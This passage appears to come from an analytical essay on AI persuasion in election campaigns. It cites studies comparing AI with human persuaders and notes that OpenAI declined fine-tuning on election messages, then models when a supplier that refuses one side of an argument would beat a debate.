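Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns with the most capable AI could beat rivals with better arguments or more talented people. Their results suggest that a campaign without AI couldn't easily make up the difference by hiring. Among 275 human persuaders in their first two studies, the best had an estimated effect of 9.9 percentage points, 4.0 below the AI. AI's lead was also larger among people who had started out less favourable to the stance, who are the ones a campaign most needs to convert. (Some of this may be because people who already agree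 have less room to move.)

Campaigns with access to the same model might still not be equally persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that the best instructions differ from model to model, so a campaign that can afford to test its instructions on thousands of people has an advantage over one that has to guess.

AI companies can also refuse to train models for persuasion. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media. A ban on all election training at least applies equally to all of OpenAI's customers.

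A supplier that refuses only one side of an argument could leave the audience with a single adviser. Rahman's figures give a rough idea of when that would be better than a debate. If the supplier allows the right side with probability $x$, people would be right more often than after a debate if

$$0.84x + 0.37(1 - x) > 0.70,$$

which requires $x$ to be above about 0.7. A supplier might manage that on scientific claims with good evidence behind them. On political questions without an answer key, nobody can measure $x$.
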